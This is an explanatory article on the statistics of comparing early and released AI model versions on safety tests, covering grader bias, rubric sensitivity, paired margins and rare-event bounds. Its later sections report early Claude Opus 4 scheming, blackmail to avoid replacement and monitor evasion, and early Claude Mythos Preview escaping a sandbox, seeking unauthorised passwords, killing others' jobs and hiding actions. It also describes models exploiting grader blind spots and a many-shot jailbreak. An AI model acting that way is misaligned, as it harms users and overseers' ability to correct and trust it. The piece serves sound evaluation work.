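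Suppose the early and released models both have a true violation rate of 20%, and the grader wrongly flags 5% of safe answers from each. It catches 90% of the early model's violations but only 66% of the released model's, because cautious wording surrounds them. The reported rates are then 22% and 17.2%, so the released model seems nearly 5 percentage points safer only because of how it writes.

The bias can also go the other way. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote longer and more elaborate refusals than Opus 4.7, and some disclosed more than was needed to explain the decision. A strict grader might count some of these as violations. Latif and colleagues examined 246 cases in which three graders disagreed. In 134 of them, only Claude Haiku called the answer unsafe, often because of a borderline explanation or a long discussion of a harmful topic.

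A grader related to one of the models may also bias the comparison. Agnihotri and colleagues found that SmolLM2 and GLM-4, when used as graders, counted nearly all responses to harmful requests as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 counted as compliance. But a shared maker made little difference in the recommender study, where the grader overstated the rate of missing titles by 4.1 points for a model from its own maker and by 3.9 points for the other three. A developer can check for this bias by hand-labelling answers from both models and calculating the grader's error rates for each.

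### GPT-4's rule-based reward model

The risk of bias is greater when the developer has also used the grader in training. GPT-4's second reward signal came from what OpenAI calls a rule-based reward model, which was GPT-4 itself grading answers against a written rubric. It classified each answer, sometimes using the prompt as well, into categories such as a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (for example, an evasive one), disallowed content, or a safe answer that isn't a refusal. OpenAI then rewarded GPT-4 for refusing requests known to be harmful and for not refusing requests known to be safe.

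A longer rubric in the GPT-4 card has 18 categories and sorts refusals by their exact wording. One category is for an apology that starts with "I", doesn't contain "we", and gives no reasons. Refusals that give reasons go in another. With a rubric like this, OpenAI could train the model to use particular wording as well as to avoid harm. According to *Rule-Based Rewards*, a news article in The Decoder, OpenAI has used this kind of reward since GPT-4's launch, including for GPT-4o mini.

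A model trained against a grader can earn more reward by giving fewer harmful answers or by giving harmful answers that the grader misses. If the developer measures the result with the same grader, both look like improvements. Suppose the early model's true violation rate is 35% and the grader catches 90% of its violations. After training, the true rate is 8%, but the grader catches only 40% of violations. Assuming no false alarms, the measured rates are 31.5% and 3.2%. The measured D is about 28 points, close to the true 27, but the released model breaks policy two and a half times as often as the developer reports.

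A similar grader can have many of the same blind spots, so switching to a newer model from the same family may not help much. A measure that had no part in the training is better. OpenAI charted GPT-4's rate of incorrect behaviour and how often the Moderation API flagged its answers, and both were much lower than for earlier models. The Moderation API wasn't the rule-based reward model, so its results are some reassurance, although OpenAI had also used it to help sort the training prompts.

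Latif and colleagues used the same grader, Claude Opus 4.8, for both the training and the final test of VibeThinker-3B. They separately had Opus grade a set of saved answers five times, and it gave the same verdict every time in 98.7% of cases. The grader is therefore consistent, but if the model had learned to exploit a blind spot in it, Opus would give the same wrong verdict all five times. The researchers acknowledge that their test doesn't show that Opus agrees with human judgement. Human ratings, like those in OpenAI's safe-completions experiment, are a better check.

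### How much graders disagree

Small changes to a rubric can have large effects. Zhang collected answers from six models to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them with 12 different sets of instructions. All 12 defined harm the same way, but they differed in whether they asked the grader to assess each claim separately, whether they called it a safety expert, and how they worded the rest.

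| Model tested | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0% | 4.2% |

The answers were the same each time, so the whole range comes from the grading. Rewording alone, with the structure and role unchanged, moved DeepSeek V3's rate by up to 20 points.

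Using the same instructions for both sides of a comparison doesn't remove the problem. DeepSeek V3 did worse than GPT-4.1 under all 12 sets of instructions, but the gap ranged from 10 to 32 points. GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6 were closer together, and their order depended on the instructions. Zhang had no human labels, so couldn't determine which instructions were the most accurate. Much of the variation came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests. Reporting each category separately would keep disagreements about copyright from obscuring the results for chemical and biological requests.

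Changing the grading model can even reverse D's sign. Latif and colleagues report results from three graders for the OLMo 3 base model and two versions trained from it by reinforcement learning.

| Unsafe answers according to | Base model | Trained on general tasks | Trained on maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 50% | 67% | 46% |
| GPT | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| Claude Opus | 28% | 21% | 20% |

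Training on general tasks appeared to make the model 17 points less safe when Haiku graded the answers, but 7 points safer when Opus did. The large rise in unsafe answers described earlier for this version was also based on Haiku's grades, so it is less certain than it looked. Latif and colleagues report that the graders ranked checkpoints in much the same order overall, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. That is reassuring about large differences, but the three checkpoints in the table show that the order can still change.

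Graders can also fail to grade some answers. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes declined to grade answers about chemical and biological weapons, and the researchers left those answers out. If a grader declines more often on one model's answers, perhaps because they contain more dangerous detail, leaving them out will make that model look safer than it is. A report should therefore count ungraded answers separately for each model.

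Agreement between graders also depends on the subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models grade the same answers from GPT-4o mini. One set of questions covered automated decisions about people and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and the other covered violence and similar subjects.

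| English answers | Pairs of verdicts that agree | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Is the advice or decision safe? | 74% | −0.04 |
| Is the answer about violence safe? | 92% | 0.60 |
| Does the answer about violence refuse? | 95% | 0.90 |

The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when graders agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha corrects for chance because raw agreement can be misleading. If two graders each called 90% of answers safe at random, they would still agree 82% of the time. Alpha can also be low when nearly every answer gets the same label, but here the graders did disagree. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other five graders were much more lenient.

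These results suggest that automatic graders are more reliable at judging obvious harms and plain refusals than at judging advice that may be unsafe because of what it leaves out. In one of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' examples, the grader marked an English answer as safe but marked its Hindi translation as unsafe for lacking warnings, although neither version had any.

### Changes of policy and grader

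Disagreements like Haiku's are partly about what counts as a violation, and developers also change their own definitions. Many older tests treat a refusal as the only correct response to a harmful request, while newer policies also accept the kind of safe partial answer that safe-completion training encourages. The table shows how this change could affect the invented developer's results.

| Answers to 400 harmful requests | Early model | Released model |
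|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 140 | 12 |
| Safe partial answer | 20 | 60 |
| Refusal | 240 | 328 |
| Violation rate if only refusals pass | 40% | 18% |
| Violation rate if safe partial answers also pass | 35% | 3% |

D is 22 points under the old policy and 32 under the new one. Both values are valid, but they measure different things. If the developer takes the early model's rate from an old report and grades the released model under the new policy, D will come out as 37 points, which is wrong under either policy. The released model gets little credit under the old policy for learning to help safely, so the developer should explain which policy it chose and why.

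The line between harmless and harmful responses can be unclear within a single policy. Anthropic reports that, without a system prompt, Opus 4.8's rate of harmless responses to requests about illegal drugs was about 10 points higher than Opus 4.7's. But Opus 4.8 still tended to give specific guidance on using drugs when it judged that the person would take them anyway. Anthropic says the line between reducing harm and enabling it is particularly hard to draw. Grading with a rubric that drew the line elsewhere could produce a different figure for the improvement.

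The same card describes changes to the graders in unusual detail. For single requests, both harmful and harmless, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader. It says the old grader tended to give scores at the extremes of the scale, while the new one uses the middle more and so catches moderate violations that might previously have passed as harmless. A reader who compares Opus 4.8's score with one from an older card will therefore probably underestimate the newer model.

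For longer conversations, Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.6 as both the grader and the simulated user trying to get harmful help. The new grader is slightly stricter, the new simulated user is more persuasive, and Anthropic also adjusted a few rubrics. These changes may well have improved the test, but if an older model's score falls between two cards, readers can't tell how much of the fall comes from harder conversations and how much from stricter grading. Anthropic could separate the two by having the new grader grade the old conversations.

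The general warning in OpenAI's cards for the GPT-5.6 update and GPT-6 Astra is enough to discourage comparisons between cards, but it doesn't help a reader estimate how much a change of grader affected the scores.

### Regrading, blind grading and checks by hand

A developer that keeps every answer can replace the grader and still compare versions of the model, because it can grade the old answers again. It needs to save the full text of each prompt and answer, along with the verdict, the rubric and the exact version of the grader. Latif and colleagues published 6,400 graded records from their main test of VibeThinker-3B without the answers, so nobody can use the records to check whether another grader would agree.

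When the grader changes, the developer should grade both models with both graders. Here are the results for graders A and B if the models' true violation rates are 35% and 3%.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Early model | 34.8% | 25.2% |
| Released model | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| D | 27.2 points | 22.1 points |

Each column gives a fair comparison, and both show a large improvement. Comparing across the columns gives an improvement of 31.7 points if grader A marks the early model and grader B the released one, or 17.6 points the other way round. If one column showed an improvement and the other did not, the developer would need to look at the answers before claiming anything.

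Graders shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, since someone who expects the released model to be safer may give it the benefit of the doubt. OpenAI used blind grading to test how well GPT-4 followed users' intentions. For 5,214 user prompts, graders saw one response from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, in random order and unlabelled, and they preferred GPT-4's 70.2% of the time. To compare safety in the same way, the developer can shuffle both models' answers into one batch, remove the model names, and have the whole batch graded in the same period, so that any gradual change in the graders' standards affects both models equally. Graders may still recognise a model by its style, so blind grading reduces this bias but can't remove it entirely.

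People who check an automatic grader's work shouldn't see its verdicts first. The recommender study's labelling form showed the verdicts, and the researchers acknowledge that this pulls people towards agreeing with the grader. It is also worth having two people label each answer independently and then settle any differences, as Agnihotri and colleagues did.

The hand-checked sample should include answers that the grader passed, because checking only the flagged ones can't reveal what the grader missed.

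| | Early model | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the grader | 140 | 12 |
| Flagged answers checked | 100, of which 90 are violations | 12, of which 9 are violations |
| Passed by the grader | 260 | 388 |
| Passed answers checked | 100, of which 5 are violations | 100, of which 2 are violations |
| Estimated violations among all 400 | 126 + 13 = 139 | 9 + 7.8 = 16.8 |
| Estimated violation rate | 34.8% | 4.2% |

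The corrected D is about 30.6 points, close to the original 32, so the results still support the claim of a large improvement. The correction raises the released model's estimated violation rate from 3% to 4.2%, and nearly half of those estimated violations are ones the grader missed. The estimate of missed violations is based on only two found among 100 passed answers, and one more would add about a percentage point to the rate. If the developer can label more answers, most of them should be answers from the released model that the grader passed.

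## Calculating the difference and its uncertainty

Once the same grader has marked both models' answers to the same prompts, calculating D takes one subtraction. Judging how far to trust the result is harder, because different prompts, or a second run on the same ones, would give a somewhat different D.

### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

Suppose the developer gives 500 harmful requests to both models, collects one answer from each, and sorts the prompts by result.

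| | Released model fails | Released model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model fails | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Early model passes | 7 | 393 | 400 |
| Total | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The violation rates are 20% and 5%, so D is 15 points. To find the uncertainty, the developer scores each prompt 1 if only the early model failed it, −1 if only the released model did, and 0 if the two had the same result. The average score is D:

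(82 − 7) ÷ 500 = 0.15

The variance, which measures how widely the scores spread, is the average squared score minus the square of the average:

89 ÷ 500 − 0.15² = 0.1555

Dividing the variance by the number of prompts and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. Here it is √(0.1555 ÷ 500), or about 1.76 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference, so D is 15 points, plus or minus about 3.5. The interval accounts only for chance variation in the prompts and answers, not for grader error.

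Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired calculation whenever two models answer the same questions. Treating the two rates as unrelated would give a margin of ±4.0 points, only slightly wider. Pairing helps more when the models' results are more alike. Suppose a near-final checkpoint fails 30 of the 500 prompts and the released model fails 25, with 22 in common. D is 1 point, and pairing cuts the margin from ±2.8 to ±1.3 points. That still isn't enough to show a difference. The results differ on only 11 prompts, with 8 failed only by the checkpoint and 3 only by the released model. If neither model were safer, a split at least that uneven would happen about 23% of the time.

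In the first example, D also doesn't show that the released model did worse on seven prompts. The developer should read those answers and run both models on the prompts again, since some of the failures will be due to chance. But if five of the seven prompts concern self-harm and the released model keeps failing them, safety training may have made it worse at handling that subject, despite the average improvement of 15 points.

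Checking many categories separately raises the chance of a false alarm. With 16 independent categories and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 56%. The same problem arises when comparing several checkpoints. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to any number of models and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons.

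The developer can also estimate beforehand how many prompts the test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the formula is

number of prompts = 7.85 × variance ÷ D²

For the near-final checkpoint, the variance is about 0.022 and D is 0.01, so the developer would need about 1,700 prompts, not 500. Miller's example requires 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, and he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. However, he mistakenly reduces the variance by only a third in that example, when the correlation he assumes between the models would halve it. Correcting this lowers the requirement to about 730 questions.

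*Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends calculating the number of test items in advance, running each item several times, and reporting standard errors or intervals. The Network includes the United States, Britain and the European Union. The American standards agency, NIST, sought comments on similar guidance until 31 March 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that the NIST draft also tells evaluators not to generalise beyond what a test covers. *Best Practice* deals mainly with tests of ability and leaves out refusal tests, but the arithmetic is the same whether a score counts correct answers or violations.

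### Relative and absolute change

The fall from 20% to 5% is an absolute reduction of 15 points and a relative reduction of 75%. When both rates are low, the two measures can give very different impressions. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 illustrate only the arithmetic, because these are separate releases, not an early and a final version of one model.

| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Difference | Ratio |
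|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 98.43% (±0.30) | 98.96% (±0.22) | −0.53 points | 0.99 |
| Harmful responses | 1.57% | 1.04% | 0.53 points | 1.5 |
| Harmful responses, standard mode | 2.08% | 1.73% | 0.35 points | 1.2 |
| Harmful responses, extended thinking | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71 points | 3.0 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.07% (±0.07) | 0.45% (±0.20) | −0.38 points | 0.16 |

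Opus 4 gave harmful responses at about one and a half times Sonnet 3.7's rate, although the models' harmless-response rates look almost identical and Anthropic describes their performance as similar. In a million requests like these, Opus 4 would give 15,700 harmful responses and Sonnet 3.7 would give 10,400. The relative difference depends on the baseline, since the gap is 51% of Sonnet 3.7's harmful-response rate but 34% of Opus 4's.

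Anthropic doesn't define "±" beside the table. If it means a 95% margin, as the company's phrase "margin of error" suggests, the difference is 0.53 ± 0.37 points, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 2. If it means one standard error, the 95% margin on the difference is ±0.73 points, and the models might not differ at all. A report should therefore define its margins and give both violation rates, so readers can calculate the absolute and relative change.

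### Several answers to each prompt

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, part of the uncertainty in D comes from having only one answer per prompt. The rest comes from the choice of prompts. Collecting K answers to each prompt from each model and averaging them shrinks only the first part:

variance = part due to prompts + (part due to answers ÷ K)

Suppose repeated runs show that two-thirds of the variance of 0.1555 comes from the answers. The table shows the margin on D with 500 prompts.

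| Answers per prompt from each model | Margin for these 500 prompts | Margin for all requests of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| 5 | ±1.3 points | ±2.4 points |
| 20 | ±0.6 points | ±2.1 points |

A developer can use the narrower margin to describe how the models differ on these prompts, but needs the wider one to make a claim about harmful requests in general. The wider margin can't fall below ±2.0 points however many answers the developer collects. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the agency's statistical guidance of February 2026, makes the same distinction and warns that two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider population of questions.

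A common mistake is to treat five answers to each of 500 prompts as 2,500 independent results, which would give a margin of ±1.5 points instead of the correct ±2.4. Using 2,500 different prompts would achieve ±1.5, so new prompts reduce the margin more than repeats do, if the developer can produce enough good ones.

Repeats help more when the models' answers to the same question vary more. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that randomness in the answers usually contributed more uncertainty than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem could detect was about 11 points. Pairing alone or averaging repeated answers alone reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

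One of Wang's examples is close to an early-versus-released comparison because it involves two training runs that began from the same checkpoint. On 500 programming tasks, the paired difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, too small to rule out chance. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. These tasks test ability, and averaging would help less with a model that refuses a request almost every time, because its responses vary less.

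Lowering the temperature would also make answers more consistent, but Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the uncertainty due to the choice of questions. In a safety test, it can also hide failures. A model that gives a harmful answer to a prompt 30% of the time at the normal setting may refuse every time at a temperature of zero, while users at the normal setting still get harmful answers.

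### Prompts that are variants of one another

Developers often enlarge a prompt set by rewording or translating the same requests. The variants add less information than new requests would, because a model that fails one version is likely to fail the others. If each request has m versions and the paired scores within a group have a correlation of r, the set is worth roughly

number of prompts ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

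independent prompts. Suppose the 500 prompts are really 100 requests, each worded in five ways.

| Correlation within a group | Worth this many independent prompts | Margin on D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | ±3.5 points |
| 0.5 | 167 | ±6.0 points |
| 1 | 100 | ±7.7 points |

A D of 15 points would survive even the widest margin, but a D of 5 points would not.

Miller found effects of this size with Anthropic's models. MGSM asks the same 250 maths questions in ten languages, and allowing for the groups made the standard error 1.9 times as large. Its 2,500 questions therefore gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error tripled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it grew by only 10%. Because the effect varies so much between tests, a developer has to measure it rather than assume a standard correction.

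Anthropic seems to have made some allowance for this in its margins for Opus 4. The margins on the model's harmless-response rate are ±0.40 points in standard mode and ±0.26 with extended thinking. If errors in the two modes were independent, the margin on their average would be ±0.24, but Anthropic reports ±0.30. We would expect a wider margin if the same prompts tend to produce harmful responses in both modes.

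*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles rewordings by resampling. It draws whole questions at random, with all their variants, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times to see how much the difference varies. It also compares two samples from a single model, where the true difference is zero. The invented developer could do this by running the early model twice. If D between the two runs often falls outside the calculated margin, the margin is too narrow.

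That fault may be common. The study cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of the 500-prompt example, its real margin would be between ±5.8 and ±8.6 points.

### Behaviour too rare to estimate

The usual formula for a margin of error is unreliable when failures are very rare. Anthropic reports that Opus 4 with extended thinking refused 0.02% (±0.05%) of harmless requests, a range that extends below zero. When a test finds no failures, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the test had proved that failure was impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred items and recommends methods designed for small samples.

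If a test of n independent runs produces no failures, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is approximately 3 ÷ n. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the approximation.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs |
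|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Suppose the early model did something alarming once in 1,000 runs. Seeing no instances in 1,000 runs of the released model would be weak evidence of improvement, because a model with an unchanged rate would produce that result more than a third of the time. The developer needs about 3,000 runs without an instance to conclude that the released model's rate is below one in 1,000. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that earlier versions concealed forbidden actions in under 0.001% of interactions, and concluding that the released model's rate is lower would take at least 300,000 runs without an instance.

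Even 3,000 clean runs of the released model don't prove that the rate fell, because the early model's rate, estimated from a single incident in 1,000 runs, could be anywhere from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, a single incident in the 4,000 runs would come from the early model a quarter of the time. The developer may do better to spend its budget on more runs of the early model, to find out how common the behaviour was originally.

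The runs also have to be independent and resemble the situations of interest. Thirty runs in each of 100 scenarios make 3,000 runs, but if the model always or never misbehaves in a given scenario, they count as only 100, and the upper bound is 3% rather than 0.1%. Even a bound of 0.1% allows 1,000 failures in a million similar requests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare failures from small tests. They estimated each prompt's probability of producing a harmful output, which can be above zero even if the model refuses every time in an ordinary test. They then took the ten highest probabilities and extended the trend to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the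 true value.

A developer could make the same forecast for an early and a released model to compare their worst prompts as well as their averages. But a factor of ten is a wide margin, and about a third of the forecasts of the worst result were too low across all the sizes Jones and colleagues tried. They also mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which is quicker than grading full answers but can miss other outputs that give the same help.

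## When early versions misbehave: Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

The comparisons so far have mostly counted harmful answers to harmful requests. A model that can use a computer may also misbehave while working on an ordinary task, for example by deceiving its user or getting round a restriction. A developer can compare two versions on the share of runs in which this happens. Anthropic reported serious behaviour of this kind in early versions of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview, and said that the final version of each behaved better. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

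### Apollo's advice on the early Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave an early snapshot to Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. A model schemes when it covertly works towards a goal in ways its developer or user would not accept.

Apollo Research's tests put the model in an invented workplace where misbehaving would help it reach a goal. In one, a company is about to replace the model with a version that has different priorities, and the model has access to the computers involved. According to Apollo's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025), the prompt states a goal and may add a "strong goal nudge", which tells the model that nothing else matters. In one of the seven tasks, which tests whether a model will deliberately do badly in an exam, Apollo can leave out the goal as well as the nudge, so any misbehaviour has to come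 from the model's training.

Apollo reported that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned afterwards. In some runs it forged documents, left notes for later versions of itself, or wrote programs meant to restore its preferred settings. These attempts would probably have failed in practice, and Apollo didn't think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe this way. But the snapshot deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, inside the company or to the public.

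Anthropic published this advice in the system card and largely agreed with the findings, which matched what its own staff had seen. It called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning. Anthropic thought most, but not all, of the result came from the snapshot being far too obedient to system prompts that asked for harmful behaviour, a fault Anthropic had not yet corrected when Apollo ran the tests. Most of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue a goal at any cost, and none resembled the instructions given to an ordinary assistant.

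### How Anthropic reduced the obedience

Anthropic had found the same obedience in its own tests. Given a suitable system prompt, early snapshots would help a user buy drugs and stolen identities in a simulated online market, or give advice on attacking infrastructure. Anthropic also ran a narrower test with products designed to deceive their users, such as a medical advice app that sells sham treatments. Early snapshots almost always went along with these prompts, while the final Opus 4 complied at the much lower rate of earlier Claude models.

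This is a true comparison of early and released versions, using the same kind of test for both, and it shows a large drop. But Anthropic describes the results in words instead of giving rates. "Almost every case" could mean 90% or 99%, and without the number of prompts, nobody can calculate a margin of error for the difference.

While looking for the cause, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. Anthropic didn't think the omission was the only cause, and it changed its fine-tuning in several other ways over multiple rounds. Comparing the early snapshot with the released model therefore supports the claim that the changes together reduced compliance, but it doesn't show how much the missing data contributed. To measure that, Anthropic would have had to restore the dataset and change nothing else.

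Comparing the snapshot with the released model would also overstate what Anthropic's safety training usually adds, because some of the drop comes from fixing the company's own mistake.

The improvement was uneven. When a system prompt told the final Opus 4 that it had already escaped from Anthropic's servers, the model generally continued the escape. Anthropic regards this as a form of the same obedience, in which the model defers to its own past actions. Anthropic had added training against this behaviour only very late. Another weakness hardly changed from earlier models. If an attacker supplied a long invented conversation in which the assistant repeatedly gave harmful help, Opus 4 complied with the next harmful request about 25% of the time.

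An early checkpoint sometimes behaved like the deceptive AI in a research paper Anthropic had published. Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 transcripts from that research in the model's pretraining data. It largely removed the behaviour by training the model on prompts from the paper, with replies based on how Sonnet 3.7 behaved. But because the model had already seen the material, Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to the paper, and a better score on them would have been weak evidence of improvement.

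### Judging the final Opus 4 by similar tests

Anthropic released Opus 4 without results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It said it believed the model's behaviour in such scenarios was now roughly in line with that of other deployed models. It based this mainly on its own automated audit.

In the audit, a Claude model acts as the user and tries to get the model under test to behave badly. Anthropic's staff wrote 207 starting instructions for this auditor, some for situations much like Apollo's, in which the model under test seems to have a chance to undermine its safeguards. The auditor can invent a system prompt, simulate tools, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. The audit of the final Opus 4 produced 414 conversations, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored each one on ten measures.

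The audit is broader than Apollo's seven tasks, and an auditor that adapts is a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. But the audit can't replace the missing Apollo result for the final model. The early snapshot's result came from Apollo's tasks and the final model's from the audit, which used different scenarios and a different grader, so the difference between the two results would be meaningless.

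Some of Anthropic's other results also fit poorly with the claim that Opus 4 was in line with other models. In one scenario, the model could only blackmail an engineer or accept being replaced. The final Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84% of runs even when its replacement supposedly shared its values, and it did so more often than earlier models. In the audit, a classifier found surprising high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested in 58 of the 414 conversations with Opus 4, compared with 45 for Sonnet 3.7. That difference of 3.1 percentage points could be due to chance, since the margin of error is about ±4.5 points.

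Anthropic had also used some prompts from the audit in training, which could have made the audit's results look too good. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) puts the number at a few dozen and says that they made no appreciable difference, even to the behaviours they targeted. The audit also gained dozens of new scenarios after that, so it seems unlikely that Opus 4 had simply learned to pass it. The early test results did affect training more broadly, though, because Anthropic used them to decide how much harmlessness training to give the model and how strongly to emphasise system prompts.

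Any repair of this kind faces a more general objection. Testers find the faults that are easiest to see, and the developer trains against those, so the final model will look better whether the training removed the underlying tendency or only its most visible forms.

Anthropic argued in the system card that Opus 4 wasn't capable of hiding so well. If it often made subtle attempts to preserve itself, some would be clumsy enough to notice, but staff had seen only blatant ones. Anthropic also tested whether the model could complete a harmful side task without making another AI model, which was monitoring it, suspicious. Opus 4 never managed this when the monitor could read its reasoning, because it kept mentioning the side task. When it could reason in private, it succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 25% for Sonnet 3.7.

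The 2025 risk report weakens that argument a little. With private reasoning, Opus 4 succeeded 26% of the time and Sonnet 3.7 16%, which reverses the order. Anthropic still considered the rates low, although it wasn't confident it had got the best performance out of the models.

The report also describes a less obvious fault that Anthropic had underestimated before release. The first results were largely encouraging because Opus 4 tended to push back sensitively early in a conversation when a user seemed to have delusions. Larger tests after release showed that it became less reliable if the simulated user kept insisting. It isn't clear whether the more dramatic faults distracted anyone from this one.

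Anthropic also searched the model's written reasoning for signs of deception. It found them in only 0.15% of the final model's outputs, and results from earlier in training were similar, even when the model was behaving more erratically. Anthropic took this as further evidence that the model had no coherent hidden goal. That may be right, but the search can't count as evidence of improvement if it gave similar results for the worse versions. The search may be unable to detect the behaviour that Apollo found.

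### Apollo's retest of the released Opus 4

Apollo later ran its tests on the released model and published the results on 19 June 2025, about a month after the release. Anthropic had no results of its own, partly because Apollo hadn't shared the full details of its tests. Apollo could still have run them before the release if it had received the final version in time.

| | Strong goal nudge | No nudge, or no goal |
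|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the released model schemed less | 4 | 5 |
| Tasks on which it schemed more | 3 | 1 |
| Overall scheming rate | No significant change | Roughly halved |

The halving in the right-hand column is the best evidence that Anthropic's further training improved the model's behaviour in these scenarios. But the lower rate still exceeded that of every Sonnet model Apollo Research tested, so Opus 4 was not in line with Anthropic's other models. Anthropic may have meant to include other companies' models too. Apollo notes that it called the early snapshot's rates unusually high before testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

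The left-hand column is a problem for Anthropic's explanation because the scheming rate fell clearly only where there was no pressure in the prompt. If the early snapshot schemed mainly because it was too obedient, and training made it less obedient, the rate should have fallen most where the pressure was strongest.

One possible reason is that Anthropic's training dealt with system prompts with harmful aims, while Apollo's goals, such as promoting renewable energy, sound admirable. A model could learn to reject a bad goal and still go too far in pursuit of a good one. The released version may also have been less inclined to scheme but better at it, so that the two changes cancelled out. Apollo concedes that its tests mix ability and inclination in a way that is hard to separate. Whichever explanation is right, obedience to harmful prompts seems to be only part of the cause.

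Apollo calculated the overall rates by pooling every run from the seven tasks. This is reasonable for a claim about those tasks, but repeating one task, like rewording a single request, provides little evidence about other tasks. If each task counts as one observation, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The retest is therefore much weaker evidence about scheming in general than about scheming in these scenarios.

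When Apollo gave its original advice, it didn't know how Anthropic had trained the snapshot or which safeguards would surround it, and in June it was still unsure whether it had been too cautious. It described the advice as a soft recommendation not to deploy that checkpoint before further investigation and safety training, and said that people had sometimes misunderstood it. By that description, the advice doesn't conflict with the release, because Anthropic did train the model further. But before the release, nobody used the tests that had prompted the advice to check whether the training had worked.

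### Incidents with early versions of Claude Mythos Preview

Much of the evidence about Claude Mythos Preview came from real work inside Anthropic. In April 2026 the company gave the model to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity and decided against a general release, so "released" here means the version those partners received.

Anthropic made an early version widely available to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a new 24-hour check for signs of misalignment. The check found no evidence of coherent harmful goals, but it missed the most worrying behaviour, which became apparent only as staff used the model. Anthropic later concluded that the check had included too few long tasks, and that a day of testing was more likely to catch blatant failures than rare ones.

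A few dozen significant incidents followed. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Early versions also searched for passwords they weren't supposed to have, posted internal material publicly, and shut down other people's jobs along with the one they had been asked to stop. In a few cases, they hid what they had done. Anthropic reports that nearly all the significant incidents, and all the most severe ones, involved earlier versions from before some of its most effective training.

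A count of incidents isn't a rate, however, and its meaning depends on how much staff used each version. Suppose the early versions accounted for five-sixths of all use and the final version for one-sixth, and that both were equally likely to cause an incident. The chance that six severe incidents would all involve early versions is

(5/6)⁶ = 33%

If there were 30 significant incidents, at least 28 of them would involve early versions about 10% of the time by chance. If early and final versions were used equally, chance would almost never produce such a split. Anthropic would therefore need to report how much each version was used for these incidents to support its claim.

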